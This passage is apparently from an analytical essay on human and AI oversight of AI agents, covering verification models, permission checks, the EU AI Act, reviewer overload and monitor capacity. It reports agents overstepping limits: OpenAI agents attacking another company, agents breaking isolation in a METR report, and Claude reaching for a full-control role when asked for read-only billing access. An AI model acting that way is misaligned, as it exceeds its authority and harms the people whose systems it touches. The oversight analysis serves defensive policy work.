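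The equation for experience adds time spent on measurable work and on deliberate practice, then subtracts what people forget, but it leaves out learning from review. If engineers also learn by reading other people's code closely, as many of them believe, experience would fall more slowly than the model predicts.

Catalini and colleagues assume a large penalty when AI checks AI, because the two may make the same mistakes. In their model, this penalty makes AI systems drift away from what people want much faster than they do under human verification. But even a checker that shares many of the agent's blind spots catches some errors. It makes matters worse only if people trust it too much and drop a better check. In Anthropic's experiment, AI replaced a weaker human check and caught many more dangerous commands.

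The model is most useful for explaining when unverified deployment is profitable. In the model, a shortage of affordable checks leads to unverified deployment only if companies also escape much of the cost of failure.

### Whether companies do wait

Users of coding agents often prefer speed to checks. In Anthropic's data, 62 percent of users had at some point turned off permission requests or told Claude not to ask again about a type of command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Business customers who adopted auto mode shipped about 25 percent more pull requests. This was not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that waiting for approvals slows developers down. Convenience could explain these choices without any pressure from competitors.

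Competition does not always prevent companies from accepting delays, even leading AI companies. The typical firm in Chen and Stratton's data accepted slower merges and put more labour into review. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release while it strengthened its safeguards. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold and told reporters that it would not pass the cost of the new monitoring on to customers.

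But OpenAI paused after its agents had attacked another company, when continuing would have been embarrassing as well as risky. The pause is weaker evidence that a company would wait if nobody outside had noticed the danger. Days earlier, Anthropic had argued that it didn't need to slow down because its own safeguards were good enough. According to The Next Web, Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom told Axios that OpenAI's effort looked genuine, but that he expected its strength and duration to depend partly on market pressure.

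### Laws that require human oversight

Governments can make companies provide checks they would otherwise skip. The best-known example is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires makers of high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess loan applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse a decision, and stop the system. For most uses of remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

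These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, including hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Most coding agents fall outside the high-risk rules.

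The main objection to such laws is that a company can formally comply by using a reviewer who can't do the job. If a caseworker has to confirm 200 AI recommendations in an eight-hour day, she has 2.4 minutes for each, including the time to open the file. Even with full authority to overrule the system, she may almost never find a reason to. Her signature then makes the decision look safer than it is, and she may be blamed for an error she had no real chance of catching.

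In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people generally can't perform the oversight expected of them, and that the policies create a false sense of security. He wants agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

Article 14 partly meets the objection, because it requires oversight to be effective and to suit the level of risk. It also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, but awareness may not help much, since even training doesn't prevent that bias. The Article sets no minimum time per decision and no share of errors that overseers must catch. A regulator could ask for results from a test like Anthropic's, which mixes known errors into ordinary cases. If the caseworker approved 86 percent of those errors, her oversight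 would clearly not be effective.

### Reducing what depends on review

The strongest opposing argument is that people can't check everything but don't need to. Someone has to catch a serious error only if it can happen and do lasting harm, and a company can often prevent the error or the lasting harm without hiring a reviewer.

An organization with too few reviewers can start by ranking work by risk. Based on the figures in Adams and colleagues' example, reviewers with time for only a tenth of Meta's changes would see 60 percent of the dangerous ones if they read what the risk model flagged, and 10 percent if they chose at random. Ranking therefore makes better use of scarce reviewers, but it can't replace other safeguards because reviewers would not see the remaining 40 percent.

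Limits on permissions also work in those unseen cases. An agent that can only read billing records can't delete them, however badly it misunderstands its instructions. At Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and it tried to use a role with full control over the account. Auto mode stopped it, but no check would have been needed if the agent had lacked the power to grant that role. After the July incident, OpenAI reduced standing privileges and required stronger isolation for code that models write.

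These limits take work to maintain, and they can fail. Anthropic calls isolation safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new thing the agent may do. Isolation also failed in METR's report, where the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. But someone sets a permission once and can test it many times, while a reviewer has to judge every request correctly.

Mistakes do less harm when they can be reversed. If the calendar agent moves old reminders to an archive for 30 days instead of deleting them, the developer can restore any that users miss. Auto mode is based on similar reasoning and concentrates on actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. But no one can make a password secret again once it is public, and the developer can restore archived reminders only if somebody notices within the 30 days that they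 are gone.

A company can also slow the inflow, as curl did with its limit on open pull requests. Catalini and colleagues derive a ceiling of this kind for AI in general. If people will accept a total risk of X, the amount of work they can safely give to AI agents is at most

X / ((1 − τ)(1 − s)),

where τ is how closely the agents follow people's intentions, from 0 to 1, and s is the share of their work that people can verify. At τ = 0.95 and s = 0.6, the denominator is 0.02. Raising s to 0.8 halves it, which doubles the amount of work allowed, and so does raising τ to 0.975. By this reckoning, better-behaved agents can substitute for more human checking.

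Nobody can measure τ that precisely, so a company would need a cruder limit. If its staff can properly investigate ten alerts a day and one agent session in 50 raises an alert, it can run 500 sessions a day. To run 1,000, it would need twice as many investigators or half as many alerts per session. Giving agents fewer permissions could reduce alerts, but so could making the monitor less sensitive, so before allowing more sessions the company would have to plant known misconduct and confirm that the monitor still flags it.
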